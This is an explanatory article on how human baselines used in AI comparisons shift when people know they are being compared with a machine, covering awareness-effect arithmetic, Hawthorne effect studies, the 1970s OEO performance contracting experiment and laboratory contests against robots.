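# How human baselines shift when workers know they are being compared with an AI

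## What a human baseline is and how knowing about an AI can move it

A human baseline is a measurement of human performance that researchers compare with an AI's. A model's score of 68 per cent on a test means little until researchers know how people score on the same questions. Claims that a system is "near human" or "superhuman" therefore rest on two measurements, and the human one is often less reliable. It depends on who took part, what they had to work with and how hard they tried. It can also change when people learn that an AI is doing the same work, because they may try to beat it, get discouraged, use it themselves, skew the result to suit their interests or decline to take part.

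The most familiar human baselines come from benchmarks, fixed sets of test questions on which developers score their models. The baseline is usually a single number that the benchmark's makers collected once. Workplaces such as hospitals produce baselines through shadow trials (also called silent trials), in which an AI runs on live cases without showing its output to the people doing the work, and researchers later compare the two sets of decisions. Baselines also come from experiments. Some compare people with a model on the same tasks. Others, known as uplift studies, compare people who have access to an AI with people who do not, and the group without the AI supplies the baseline. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids the term "uplift" because access to an AI can also make people perform worse. A few experiments give one group a placebo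 in the form of a sham AI, a display that looks like an AI tool but offers no useful help.

These baselines are poorly documented. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 101 reports introducing tests of visual question answering, in which a person or a model answers a question about a picture. Fifty-two gave no human baseline, and another 28 gave a score without the number of people tested. The team then collected human baselines on 960 pictures with questions. Participants saw each picture either for 80 milliseconds or for as long as they liked, and read the question either before or after seeing it. Online participants who saw the picture briefly and read the question afterwards got 66.9 per cent right, while those who read the question first and had unlimited time got 81.0 per cent. On one benchmark the difference reached 24 points. Of 20 models, 13 beat the people who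 saw the picture briefly and six beat those who had the question first and unlimited time. Seven models therefore rank above or below people depending on these conditions, which the original reports almost never state.

These conditions differed in what people could see and had nothing to do with a rival, but they give a sense of scale. Differences of this size can easily hide an awareness effect of a few points, so researchers can find one only if they hold everything else about the test fixed. That is hard to do with published figures. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, describe well-known comparisons that omit the number of participants or how they were recruited, and one claim of better-than-human image classification that relied on a single human annotator. Reporting standards have begun to cover more of these details.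 McCaslin and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, want developers to state how many people took the test, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. Kang and colleagues' list of details to report ranges from viewing distance to the agreement between participants, but does not include what participants knew about the models.

### The awareness effect

The unperturbed human reference is the performance the same people would show on the same work if they did not know of the comparison. The awareness effect, written δ, is their performance when they know minus their performance when they do not. Let A be the AI's score and H the unperturbed reference. People who know of the comparison score H + δ, so

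measured gap = A − (H + δ) = (A − H) − δ

The measured gap between model and people is the true gap minus δ.

Suppose a model scores 68 and the unperturbed reference is 65, so the model's true lead is 3 points. If people hear about the model and rivalry raises their score by 5 points, they score 70 and appear to lead by 2. If the news demoralizes them and lowers their score by 5 points, they score 60 and the model appears to lead by 8. The order reverses whenever δ is larger than the model's true lead, so close results are the most likely to reverse. A model that is 30 points ahead will stay ahead under any δ of this size, but the reported margin will still be wrong.

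Whether 65 is the right human number depends on what the comparison is for. If people can score 70 when a rival spurs them on, they were in some sense capable of 70 all along. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* takes up an argument by the psychologist Chaz Firestone, who distinguishes performance, what someone does on a task, from competence, the underlying ability. The unperturbed reference measures performance. A firm that wants to know whether a model would do better than its staff do on an ordinary day needs the 65. A researcher interested in the limits of human ability might well prefer the 70, and would want to label it as a measure of competence.

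In an uplift study both sides of the comparison are people, and both can shift. Let T and C be the scores that the groups with and without AI would reach unperturbed:

estimated gain = (T + δ_T) − (C + δ_C) = (T − C) + (δ_T − δ_C)

Suppose participants with the AI score 80, and controls who don't know about the AI group score 70. The gain from the AI is 10 points. If the controls find out and work harder, scoring 74, the estimated gain falls to 6. If finding out discourages them and they score 66, the estimated gain rises to 14. The estimate changes in both cases even though the AI helps its users by the same amount.

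The two terms cancel if both groups shift by the same amount, which is the usual reason for not worrying much about such effects in randomized trials, but one group can shift more than the other. Hnilo (2026), in *RCTs, Awareness, and Assignment Effects*, ran a field experiment around a programme in India that tests farmers' soil and advises them on fertilizer. In some villages a public lottery decided who would get the test, and in others a computer did. In both, someone read out the names at a meeting a month before any results arrived. The experiment also included villages where nobody knew of the programme and villages where every farmer received it. Farmers who lost the public lottery changed their farm practices, their use of inputs and their handling of money before anyone had received a soil test. Farmers who won behaved like those in the villages where everyone took part. So δ_C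 moved and δ_T did not, and the estimated effect of the programme was negative in the lottery villages and indistinguishable from zero in the others. No AI was involved and the farmers were not competing with anything, but the experiment shows that a control group can shift when the treatment group does not.

Aldashev, Kirchsteiger and Sebald (2017), in *Assignment Procedure Biases in Randomised Policy Experiments*, model how the way people are assigned to a treatment can affect how hard they work. Each participant chooses an effort e, which carries a burden of e². The chance of success is t × e, where t is 1 with the treatment and ½ without it. Someone who weighs only success against this burden maximizes te − e² by choosing e = t/2, which is one half with the treatment and one quarter without. The model then adds reciprocity, so people who feel well treated by the experimenter work harder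 than this and people who feel passed over work less. If the experimenter assigns people privately, both responses inflate the estimated gain from treatment. An open lottery gives less cause for resentment and reduces the bias, and it can even lead to an underestimate.

Hnilo's farmers fit this only in part, because the controls moved most in the open lottery. The formula also treats δ as something to add or subtract, but knowing about the comparison could change how well the treatment works, and then simple subtraction would not recover the true gain. Hnilo derived tests for this and found that the effect of knowing and the effect of the treatment were separable in the soil programme, though that may not hold in other programmes.

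### How a baseline moves

The best-known way that knowing about an AI can raise a human baseline is compensatory rivalry, in which a comparison group works harder because it knows it is up against a new method or machine. This is also called the John Henry effect, after the steel driver of American folklore who raced a steam drill. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* describes a modern version in which participants learn that they are in the "no AI" condition and work harder to prove that they can match the people who have AI.

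Effort can fall for two reasons. Resentful demoralization is reduced effort by a comparison group that knows it has been denied something useful. The methodologists Cook and Campbell, whom Aldashev and colleagues quote, expected to see it in factories, where workers with the worse deal might retaliate by lowering output, and in schools, where pupils might lose heart. The discouragement effect is reduced effort in a contest because the rival is performing strongly. It doesn't require a grievance, since someone who concludes that extra work will not win may sensibly save the energy. Researchers use these terms loosely. A widely cited definition by Duflo and colleagues counts every reaction of a comparison group, including slacking off, as the John Henry effect. If that name is kept for extra effort alone, readers can tell the sign of δ from the label.

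Gaming means changing one's behaviour to influence the result of a measurement or how it will be used. Workers can lower their scores if they expect a high figure to become next year's quota, or raise them if they expect to lose their jobs over a poor one. At the Hawthorne telephone factory near Chicago in the early 1930s, fourteen men assembling switching equipment held their output down because they feared that the company would cut the rate it paid per piece. Aldashev and colleagues deliberately exclude gaming from their model by assuming that participants do not know a policy is being tested. Participants who knew would have a long-term interest in the outcome and might act on it. It is harder to assume that workers don't know about the test when it involves an AI that could take over part of their job.

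Convergence happens when human work becomes more like the AI's because people use it, copy it or have come to depend on it. In an uplift study this can happen during the experiment, when controls quietly open a chatbot or borrow templates from colleagues in the other group. The control score then drifts towards the treated score, and the AI looks less useful than it is. Dependence works more slowly. In one experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people who had previously worked with an AI solved 78 per cent of test problems without it, against 85 per cent for people who had never had it. Convergence counts towards δ only when awareness of the comparison causes it, as when a participant opens a chatbot because of the comparison. Someone whose unaided skill has faded would score lower whether or not anyone mentioned a comparison, so that loss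 is a change in H.

Finally, selection changes the baseline by changing who is in it. People who agree to take part in research differ from people who refuse, and if the mention of an AI discourages confident or fearful people from taking part, the average shifts even though no individual works differently. This shift is not part of δ, which holds the people constant. If the controls who find the tasks hardest drop out, the remaining control group is more skilled, which by the formula above raises C and shrinks the estimated gain. *Principles and Guidelines* gives this same example but lists it as something that inflates the apparent effect of the AI.

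### Being observed and being compared

The Hawthorne effect is a change in people's behaviour caused by knowing that they are being studied, whether or not they have a rival. It can affect anyone who takes part in a laboratory study, and it is easily confused with the effect of knowing about an AI.

Three groups would be enough to separate the Hawthorne effect from δ. The first does its ordinary work and doesn't know about the study. The second does the same work and knows that researchers are recording it. The third knows this too, and also knows that the researchers will compare its results with a model's. The Hawthorne effect is the difference between the first and second groups, and δ is the difference between the second and third. A study with only the first and third groups measures the sum of the two effects. A study with only the second and third isolates δ, though observation may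 already have changed both groups' performance. Hnilo makes much the same distinction formally, linking the Hawthorne effect to a variable for knowing that one is in a study, and the John Henry effect to a variable for knowing one's own and other people's treatment status.

The effect of knowing about a rival can be divided further into an information effect and an opponent effect. The information effect is the change caused by what people are told about the rival, and the opponent effect is the change caused by how the rival behaves. *Descriptions of artificial opponents shape human competitive behaviour* (2026) varied both the opponent and its description to separate the two. A shadow trial avoids these effects as long as the staff do not know about it.

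### The evidence on the Hawthorne effect

Researchers have studied the effects of being observed far more than the effects of being compared with an AI. That research began at Western Electric's Hawthorne plant, where engineers varied the lighting between 1924 and 1927 in rooms where women assembled relays and wound coils. In the textbook account, output rose with every change, even when the engineers dimmed the lights. Most scholars thought the records had been destroyed, and nobody had properly analysed them until Levitt and List found them in archives in Milwaukee and Boston for *Was There Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?* (2009). They called the textbook pattern "entirely fictional". The engineers always changed the lighting on a Monday, and output jumped on those Mondays, but it jumped just as much on Mondays when the lighting stayed the same. In the second round of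 experiments, output in the test room peaked about 20 per cent above its starting level, but output also rose substantially in another room where the experiments had already ended.

Levitt and List did find hints of a subtler effect. Output was 3 to 4 per cent higher while experiments were under way, although the difference disappeared when they controlled more finely for room and month. Workers also seemed to respond a little more to changes in artificial light, which the engineers controlled and announced, than to changes in daylight.

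The term "Hawthorne effect" dates from 1953, when the psychologist John French applied it to a later study at the same plant. In that study, five women assembled relays in a separate test room from 1927 to 1932 while managers changed their rest breaks, hours and pay. Jones (1992), in *Was There a Hawthorne Effect?*, reanalysed 270 weeks of the data and found "slender or no evidence" of the effect. Average output dipped slightly in the week of a change compared with the week before. Jones acknowledges that if the special attention that came with the room was what mattered, the data amount to a single observation, because there was only one room and no control group.

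A randomized trial came much later. In *The Hawthorne Effect*, McCarney, Warner and colleagues (2007) tested the herbal extract ginkgo biloba on 176 people with dementia in and around London, and also randomized how closely they followed each patient. Half had full assessments at the start and after two, four and six months. The other half had a brief assessment at the start and a full one at six months, and received their tablets by post. At six months, the closely followed patients scored about 2 points better than the others on a 70-point scale of cognitive problems (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 3.9), roughly the benefit reported for the standard dementia drugs of the time. But they rated their own quality of life about 1.4 points lower than the others did, on a scale from 13 to 52, and carers' ratings did not differ between the groups.

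The trial is good evidence that contact with researchers can change a score, but the reason is less clear. Patients and researchers both knew who was in which group, and the closely followed patients had taken the test more often. McCarney and colleagues changed the word lists between visits to limit practice effects but could not rule them out. All the patients also knew they were in a trial, so it compared more attention with less and had no unobserved group.

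In *Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect*, McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne (2014) found 19 published studies that had set out to measure the effect, all but one from the health sciences. Twelve reported at least some statistically significant evidence of it. The pooled odds ratio was 1.17 (95% confidence interval 1.06 to 1.30), where 1 means no effect. If half of the people who are not being studied do a given thing, that ratio implies that about 54 per cent of those being studied do it. The five randomized trials that could be pooled gave a ratio of only 1.06, with an interval that included 1. The reviewers put little weight on these averages because the studies differed so much in what people did and in how they learned of the research. They concluded that taking part in research can change behaviour, that the change depends heavily on task and context, and that there is no single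 "Hawthorne effect". In a companion article, McCambridge, Kypri and Elbourne (2014) proposed replacing the term with a broader one, "research participation effects", which is also the article's title.

Later work has found much the same. *Defining and evaluating the Hawthorne effect in primary care* (Berkhout, Berbra and colleagues, 2022) followed a trial of posters promoting flu vaccination in French waiting rooms. The posters made no difference, but vaccination rose by about 3 per cent in both arms while it was falling in the surrounding district. If that was a Hawthorne effect, it cancelled out when the two arms were compared, but it would have biased any comparison between the trial's patients and an outside figure. A benchmark that compares a model's score with the scores of human volunteers is open to the same bias. Across 15 studies, the team found an odds ratio of 1.41, but the eight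 better-designed studies gave 1.04 and the seven weaker ones 1.79, so much of the apparent effect may come from poor design.

Averages near zero can hide large effects in particular circumstances. Herath, Kulas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the impact of video cameras on participant behaviour in research*, pooled nine studies that asked people whether being filmed had changed their behaviour, and 15 per cent said that it had. The studies disagreed widely and relied on self-reports. In discussing them, Herath and colleagues cite earlier work in which people reacted most when they knew the hypothesis. In most of the Hawthorne literature, participants have to guess what the researchers hope to see, but someone who has just heard that an AI will do the same tasks has much less to guess and may have a stake in the answer. The small averages for being observed are therefore a poor guide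 to the size of δ, or even to its sign.

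## Teachers compared with contractors and teaching machines

The name "John Henry effect" comes from an argument about an American school experiment that compared teachers with private companies and their teaching machines. Under a performance contract, a school district hired a company to teach a subject and paid it according to how much the pupils' test scores rose. *Performance Contracting in Education* (Hall and Stucker, 1971) reports that nearly 100 districts had tried this for reading and mathematics by 1971. The US Office of Economic Opportunity (OEO), the federal anti-poverty agency, ran a large trial of such contracts in the 1970–71 school year. The trial involved no AI, but it resembles a comparison with an AI because its result could decide whether an outside supplier took over part of the teachers' work.

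The fullest account of the experiment is *Evaluation of the Office of Economic Opportunity's Performance Contracting Experiment* (1973), by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. The experiment cost about $6 million and covered some 27,000 pupils in 18 school districts, from Anchorage to the Bronx. Six companies taught reading and mathematics in three districts each. Their pupils were in grades 1 to 3 and 7 to 9, came from poor families and were well behind in both subjects. Control pupils attended other schools in the same districts and had their usual teachers.

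Albert Shanker, a teachers' union leader who opposed performance contracting, wrote in a January 1971 column that most contractors relied heavily on programmed instruction, in which pupils work through material in small steps, or on computer-assisted instruction (Albert Shanker Institute, *Performance Contracting*, 1971). He thought the technology was not ready for wide use. He also objected to the prizes that companies gave pupils, which included transistor radios and television sets, and wanted the government to abandon the programme.

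The companies had little experience of this kind of work, though one claimed to run the country's largest system of programmed learning centres. Another said it had never done remedial work with disadvantaged children, and a third was planning to open its first learning centre that September. GAO found that almost all used similar core materials, but all six kept changing their methods during the year, so the control teachers had no single, fixed method to compete against.

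### The payment rule and the official result

Up to three quarters of a company's fee depended on standardized tests at the start and end of the year. The tests gave scores in grade equivalents, where 5.0 is the level of an average pupil starting fifth grade. Each company guaranteed a minimum gain and earned nothing for a pupil who fell short of it. One company guaranteed 1.5 grades for its older pupils. For a gain of g grades in one subject, it received

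payment = $82.50 + $150 × (g − 1.5) if g is at least 1.5, and nothing otherwise

A pupil who gained 2.0 grades in reading and 1.8 in mathematics earned the company $157.50 and $127.50, or $285 in all, while a pupil who gained 1.4 in both earned it nothing. The remaining quarter of the fee depended on five shorter tests, given during the year and based on each company's own curriculum.

The companies earned 33 per cent of the maximum on the standardized tests and 73 per cent on the shorter ones. The 73 per cent figure means little, because the company responsible for evaluation did not check the shorter tests before pupils took them, and in three districts teachers wrote nearly all of them on the spot.

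In June 1972, OEO published its conclusion that the companies "did not perform significantly better than the more traditional school systems". The averages across all 18 districts, as reproduced by GAO, are below. First grade is missing because its opening test did not convert to grade equivalents.

| Subject and grade | Companies' pupils: start | Control pupils: start | Companies' pupils: gain | Control pupils: gain |
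|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, grade 2 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Reading, grade 3 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Reading, grade 7 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Reading, grade 8 | 4.8 | 5.6 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Reading, grade 9 | 5.6 | 6.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Mathematics, grade 2 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mathematics, grade 3 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Mathematics, grade 7 | 4.7 | 5.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Mathematics, grade 8 | 5.4 | 5.9 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
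| Mathematics, grade 9 | 6.0 | 6.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Raw scores showed statistically significant differences in four of the twelve combinations of grade and subject. OEO dismissed them because none exceeded half a grade, its threshold for educational importance.

### Saretsky's argument

In 1972 the education researcher Gary Saretsky offered another explanation for this result in *Phi Delta Kappan*. He argued that the control teachers had seen the contractors as a threat and had taught better than they had in the past. If so, the companies lost to an unusually good year, and the control classes did not show what ordinary teaching achieves. The John Henry effect takes its name from a legend in which John Henry beats a steam drill but dies from the effort. The legend suggests a reason to doubt any baseline obtained this way, because people may not be able to sustain such a performance.

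*The John Henry Effect* (Saretsky, 1975) turned this into a general hypothesis and described four evaluations that seemed to fit it. The hypothesis is that control teachers or pupils "may perform atypically" if they think an innovation threatens their job, pay, status or habits of work. It doesn't specify whether they would perform better or worse.

The teachers had some reason to feel threatened. OEO had picked companies whose programmes schools could afford to adopt widely if the results were good. The agency chose the districts in May and June 1970, and most school staff did not learn that they were involved until school opened. Teacher strikes hampered the work in four districts, and unions and school officials put considerable pressure on the project in four more. Staff in several districts were openly hostile to the companies. This is evidence of how school staff in general felt, but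 it does not show how the control teachers taught.

Nobody watched the control-school teachers teach or checked their materials. A contractor did check the companies' materials for anything too close to the test questions, because the company in an earlier project in Texarkana had been caught teaching to the test. GAO pointed out that control teachers could have coached pupils for the tests or changed their lessons in other ways, and one control school turned out to have a special programme for its weakest pupils. In nine of the ten districts with figures, control classes in the first three grades spent longer on reading than the companies' classes did. In one district, they spent two hours a day on it, compared with 45 minutes in the companies' classes. The longer lessons might have been a response to the companies, but they might equally have been the normal timetable.

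### Testing the inference

Saretsky's evidence was a comparison of the control teachers with their own past. The difference between this year's gain and an earlier year's has several parts:

control gain − past gain = δ_C + change in pupils + change in testing + chance

where δ_C, as before, is the control group's awareness effect. The comparison measures δ_C only if the other three parts are close to zero, and in this experiment there are reasons to doubt each of them.

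Chance matters because unusually low or high results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones, an effect called regression to the mean. OEO gave the companies the weakest schools in each district and then looked for control schools that resembled them. Schools picked for weak results will include some that have just had bad luck. Suppose schools of this kind usually gain 0.6 grades a year, the chosen ones have recently gained 0.4, and 40 per cent of that 0.2 shortfall normally persists. Their expected gain next year is 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.52, so they would improve by 0.12 grades without anyone trying harder.

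The same problem arises if someone looks through the results for exceptional control classes. OEO noticed that control gains looked extraordinarily large in some districts and extraordinarily small in others. Someone could cite the large gains as evidence of rivalry, but could make an equally good case for demoralization from the small ones. OEO also warned that it had no data on how much normal gains varied from place to place, so a gain that looked abnormal might have been ordinary for that district.

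The control pupils also often started ahead. In 212 comparisons of opening scores within districts, the control group scored higher in 119 and the companies' group in only 18. Pupils who start ahead tend to learn faster, so this difference favoured the control classes regardless of what their teachers did. It could have produced a result much like the one Saretsky attributed to effort.

The evaluation company had about two weeks to prepare for testing before many of the schools opened. In one district the first round ended in what its monitor called "mass confusion", with widespread cheating, and pupils had to sit the tests again. In another, some pupils slept or marked answers at random, and nobody retested them. Conditions were much better at the end of the year, so pupils whose first score was too low for these reasons would appear to have made large gains. OEO assumed that such errors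 affected both groups equally, but in one district the older control pupils took the final tests in excellent conditions while many of the companies' pupils were misbehaving. Other errors probably favoured the companies. In two districts their teachers offered young pupils rewards for working hard in the test, and in one of those districts the teachers handed out sweets at the door.

The opening scores allow a rough check on the size of any surge in the control classes. Control pupils entering seventh grade read at a level of 5.0, so they had advanced 4.0 grades in six years of school, or 0.67 a year. Across all ten rows of the table, control pupils had gained an average of 0.64 grades a year before the experiment and gained 0.61 during it. The companies' pupils had been gaining 0.56 a year and gained 0.59. Neither group did much better than its past rate, so there is no sign of a general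 surge. The check is crude because it assumes steady progress, ignores the summer and averages over districts, so it could miss unusually large gains in a few schools.

It also limits how large an advantage rivalry could have hidden. If the companies' teaching was worth an extra half grade, and extra effort by the control teachers concealed all of it, then without that effort the control pupils would have gained only 0.11 grades in the year. That is about a sixth of their usual rate, which is hard to believe. But the experiment can't rule out a true advantage of 0.1 grades, which much less extra effort would have hidden.

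The control classes also could not have affected whether the companies met their own guarantees, unless the control teachers obstructed the companies. The companies guaranteed gains of between 0.5 and 1.5 grades, depending on the company and the pupils' age, and earned a third of what they could have earned on the standardized tests.

School staff may have obstructed the companies' work. GAO lists class disruptions from union opposition, a three-day shutdown, stolen and broken equipment, and open hostility between company and school staff in the two worst-affected districts. In the Bronx, pupils' results entitled the company to about $122,000, but OEO decided that conditions had made the incentive rule unfair and paid the full contract price of $288,000. Yet OEO gave the test results from both districts the same weight as any others when it judged the experiment. Threatened workers can narrow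 the measured gap by improving their own results or by making the newcomer's worse, and an average over 18 districts cannot separate the two effects.

In at least nine districts, the companies started the year without all their materials or equipment. Four companies told OEO that they took about four months to reach the state that schools normally reach in September. Late deliveries and inexperienced staff could explain much of the disappointing result even if the control classes did not change.

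GAO concluded that the experiment had left the merits of performance contracting unresolved, and that no known statistical method could reliably correct for the mismatched groups. Garfinkel and Gramlich (1973) argued in *A Statistical Analysis of the OEO Experiment in Educational Performance Contracting* that techniques did exist for dealing with imperfect matching and with errors in the opening tests, and they still found that the companies could not bring about any great improvement. Their conclusion fits the rough check above. But these corrections rely on what pupils knew at the start, so they can't account for a teacher who decides in October to work harder. The experiment is good evidence against a large benefit from the contractors. Teachers had a plausible motive for compensatory rivalry, but the experiment does not provide a measurement of δ_C.

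### Other evidence from classrooms

Education researchers had long worried about such reactions, and some added a "Hawthorne control" to their experiments, a group that receives extra attention or a novel activity but not the teaching method under test. If attention alone raised scores, this group would do better than an ordinary control group. John Adair and colleagues reviewed such experiments in 1989 and found no overall advantage for the Hawthorne controls. That weakens the idea that pupils respond to any kind of special treatment. It is weaker evidence against Saretsky's hypothesis, because a Hawthorne control group has no rival and nothing at stake. The physicist Hake considered the John Henry effect directly and argued that neither it nor the Hawthorne effect explained why interactive physics courses had better results than traditional ones, though this was a judgement on Hake's own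 findings.

Rivalry might explain one pattern in research comparing teaching media with live teachers. In a 1983 review, the educational psychologist Richard Clark pointed out that the advantage of newer media, such as computers, mostly disappeared when the same instructor had produced both versions of a course. Clark attributed this to lesson design. When different people prepare the two versions, the one for the machine may have better content or a better method, perhaps because a specialist team spent months on it. An instructor who prepares both tends to use the same material and ideas in each, so the advantage shrinks.

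Teacher effort could produce the same pattern. An instructor who has just written the computer version knows what the live class will be compared with, and may prepare more carefully or teach with more energy to avoid losing to it. If rivalry is the cause, pupils in the live class should learn more than the same instructor's pupils did before the machine was introduced, whereas a difference in design can shrink the machine's lead without any change in the live class, because the computer version no longer has the better lesson. The gap between the two versions is the same in either case, so the comparisons that Clark reviewed cannot distinguish the two explanations without a separate measurement of the live teaching.

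## Laboratory contests against a machine

Laboratory researchers can randomly vary a machine's speed while keeping the task the same, which was impossible in the classrooms of 1970. The results are mixed. People who competed with a robot arm for small cash prizes did slightly worse when the robot was fast, while students who heard that an artificial agent had beaten them on a reasoning test worked faster afterwards.

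Neither machine was an AI in today's sense, since the robot arm ran at a preset speed and the agent was only a video. Everyone in these two experiments knew about the machine, so the experiments have no unperturbed reference and cannot measure δ itself. They show how δ changes when the rival gets stronger or when people hear something different about it.

### Counting letters beside a robot

Kshirsagar, Dreyfuss and colleagues (2019), in *Monetary-Incentive Competition between Humans and Robots*, had 60 people, nearly all students, compete one at a time against a robot arm. The person and the robot each received a string of 20 characters, counted how often the letter G appeared and put a block in a bin marked 3, 4 or 5. A correct answer earned a point and brought up the next string. After a wrong answer, the person had to wait ten seconds before submitting another. Each person played ten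 two-minute rounds and could stop a round early.

The robot never made a mistake, but its speed changed at random from round to round, so its final score ranged from about 5 to 45. Participants saw its projected score before they started. The prize also varied at random, from 10 cents to $3.80. A lottery the next day decided whether the person won it, and their chance of winning depended on how their score compared with the robot's.

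On average, people scored 20.4 points and the robot 24.4. Each extra point for the robot lowered the human score by 0.043 points (standard error 0.014). An increase in the robot's score from 5 to 45 would therefore lower the human score by 1.72 points (95 per cent confidence interval roughly 0.6 to 2.8), or 8.4 per cent of the human average. Practice made a bigger difference, since the average human score rose by 2.3 points between the first round and the tenth.

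Much of the drop may come from people giving up before the two minutes were over. *Additive vs. Subtractive Earning in Shared Human-Robot Work Environments* (Dreyfuss, Heffetz and colleagues, 2023) reanalysed the data and found that each extra robot point shortened the round by 0.19 seconds. Over the robot's full range that is 7.5 seconds, enough time at the average pace to score about 1.3 of the 1.72 points lost. This estimate is rough, because people who stopped early may not have been working at the average pace, and the paper concludes that people both slowed down and stopped sooner. But the effect could well be smaller in a test that nobody can leave early.

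The experiment copied its design from one by the economists Gill and Prowse, in which people worked after seeing another person's score. Gill and Prowse's participants could not stop early, and each extra point the human rival scored lowered a participant's own score by 0.045 points. This effect is almost the same size as the robot's, though the estimate is less precise (standard error 0.026) and the effect could be due to chance. There is little sign here that people find a strong machine more discouraging than a strong person.

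A fast robot also lowered people's confidence in themselves. After each round, they rated their confidence in their ability to do the task from 1 to 7. The rating was about 0.9 points lower when the robot scored 45 than when it scored 5, although the task never changed. The difference was nearly as large after adjusting for each person's own score, so it did not just reflect poor performance. People also liked the fast robot less, but rated it as more competent.

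This effect grows with the machine's strength. On the fitted line, people score about 21.3 against the slowest robot and 19.5 against the fastest. The fastest robot scores 45, so it leads by 25.5 points, but it would lead by 23.7 if people worked as well as they do beside the slowest one. Discouragement of this kind mostly exaggerates leads that are already large and is unlikely to reverse a close result.

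### Why a strong rival can make effort worth less

Kshirsagar and colleagues set out to test an explanation based on loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. In the version they used, from the economists Kőszegi and Rabin, people judge what they get against what they expected, so missing a prize hurts more if winning had seemed likely.

Let h be the human's score and r the robot's. The chance of winning the prize was

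p = (h − r + 50) / 100

Equal scores gave a 50 per cent chance of winning, and each extra point the human scored raised that chance by one percentage point, however fast the robot was. With a $2 prize, one more point was worth 2 cents on average. Someone who weighed only the expected money against the effort would have ignored the robot.

The model adds two terms for pleasant surprise and disappointment. If C(h) is the cost of effort and v the value of the prize, a person's utility is

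U = −C(h) + pv + p(1 − p)v − λ(1 − p)pv

The third term covers winning. It happens with probability p, and the pleasure of the surprise is (1 − p)v, because an unlikely win is a bigger surprise. The fourth term covers losing, which happens with probability 1 − p and brings a disappointment of pv. The factor λ is greater than 1 for anyone who is loss-averse. The two terms combine into one:

U = −C(h) + pv − (λ − 1)p(1 − p)v

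The quantity p(1 − p) is largest when p is one half and the outcome is most uncertain. Someone with a 25 per cent chance who works harder moves towards that point, raising their hopes while still being likely to lose. Someone with a 65 per cent chance who works harder moves away from it. Leaving aside the cost of effort, one more point is worth

(v / 100) × [1 − (λ − 1)(1 − 2p)]

With a $2 prize and λ = 2, a person who has scored 20 gains 2.6 cents from another point if the robot is heading for a score of 5 (p = 0.65), but only 1 cent if it is heading for 45 (p = 0.25). A person who stops when another point is no longer worth the effort will therefore stop sooner against the faster robot.

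The data fit this prediction but not two others. A bigger prize should make people work harder and also strengthen the discouragement, because v multiplies both surprise and disappointment. Kshirsagar and colleagues found an increase of 1.15 points when the prize rose from 10 cents to $3.80, which could be chance (p = 0.073). The robot's effect was no stronger when more money was at stake. The model can fit these results if people care about winning the lottery itself, whatever the amount, but Kshirsagar and colleagues doubt that such a model would be useful in many other situations.

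They also wondered whether a robotic voice, which announced the person's chance of winning every five seconds, had distracted people from the money. In a later experiment the voice also announced the prize, and the effect of the prize hardly changed. When Dreyfuss and colleagues pooled the two experiments, an extra dollar of prize money raised the score by about a third of a point (standard error 0.135), so money probably mattered a little.

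The model also assumes that people treat each round as a separate bet. If they think about all their rounds together, a win in one can make up for a loss in another. Dreyfuss and colleagues calculate that, in a simplified case with ten equal prizes and even odds, thinking this way reduces the influence of surprise and disappointment on any one round to less than a fifth of its usual level. The researchers therefore told participants only that there would be "several paying rounds". If the theory is right, workers whose results count over hundreds of tasks may be less discouraged by a machine than people competing for a prize every two minutes.

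### A robot whose output helps

For the later experiment, in spring 2019, the same team recruited 60 new participants and changed the chance of winning to

p = (h + r) / 100

An extra human point still added one percentage point to the person's chance of winning, but now an extra robot point did too. The model predicts that a fast robot will encourage people under this formula, because it raises their chance of winning, which makes another point worth more to them. Dreyfuss and colleagues give the example of a car factory, where a fast welding robot helps the person next to it if the bonus is for total output but puts them at a disadvantage if the bonus is for keeping up with the robot.

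Each extra robot point now raised the human score by 0.023 points, or about 0.9 points over the robot's full range, but with a standard error of 0.018 the true effect could be zero. The difference in this effect between the two experiments is clearer, at 0.066 points (standard error 0.023). So a high robot score no longer discouraged people, but it may not have encouraged them either. People now liked the robot more when it was fast, and its speed reduced their confidence only a third as much as before.

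Dreyfuss and colleagues think this counts against a simpler explanation, in which people treat the robot's score as a target and give up when it is out of reach. A score of 45 is as hard to reach under one formula as under the other. But the team changed the instructions along with the formula. Participants read that they would "compete" with the robot in the first experiment and "collaborate" with it in the second. Someone who thinks of the robot as a partner has no reason to treat its score as a target, so the simpler explanation also fits both experiments.

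The experiments also compensated participants differently, with $10 in the first and course credit in the second. The second left out letters that people easily mistake for G, which may be why its participants scored higher overall (22.2 against 20.4). It is harder to see how these differences could change people's response to a fast robot, since each participant worked beside the robot at many speeds.

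The averages also combine people who reacted in opposite ways. Afterwards, participants explained how they had decided how hard to work, and two coders independently sorted the answers. Among the 60 who had competed with the robot, one coder counted 17 who worked harder when it was slow and ten who did the reverse. The other counted 20 and six. One participant reported trying hardest in the rounds where the odds were worst. A questionnaire about competitiveness did not predict how participants would respond to the robot.

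### Losing to an artificial agent

Only a minority described compensatory rivalry in the robot experiment, but it was the main result of two experiments that Nicolas Spatola and Alice Normand published in 2020, each with about 75 students. One used a test of inhibition, the ability to suppress an automatic response. The other used Raven's matrices, a reasoning test in which people work out the missing piece of a pattern.

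According to Such Science's *Machine vs human IQ test*, students in the second experiment believed an artificial agent was taking the test at the same time, but the agent was a recording of a pulsating blob in the corner of the screen. After 24 problems, the researchers told one group that the agent had beaten them and another that they had beaten the agent, using scores fixed in advance. A control group received no scores. Everyone then did a second set of problems.

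On the second set, students who thought they had lost reached correct answers faster than either of the other groups, though they did not get more answers right. This change in the human baseline would have shown up in a benchmark that measured speed, but not in one that counted only correct answers. Because the agent never did anything, the gain came entirely from the information the students received.

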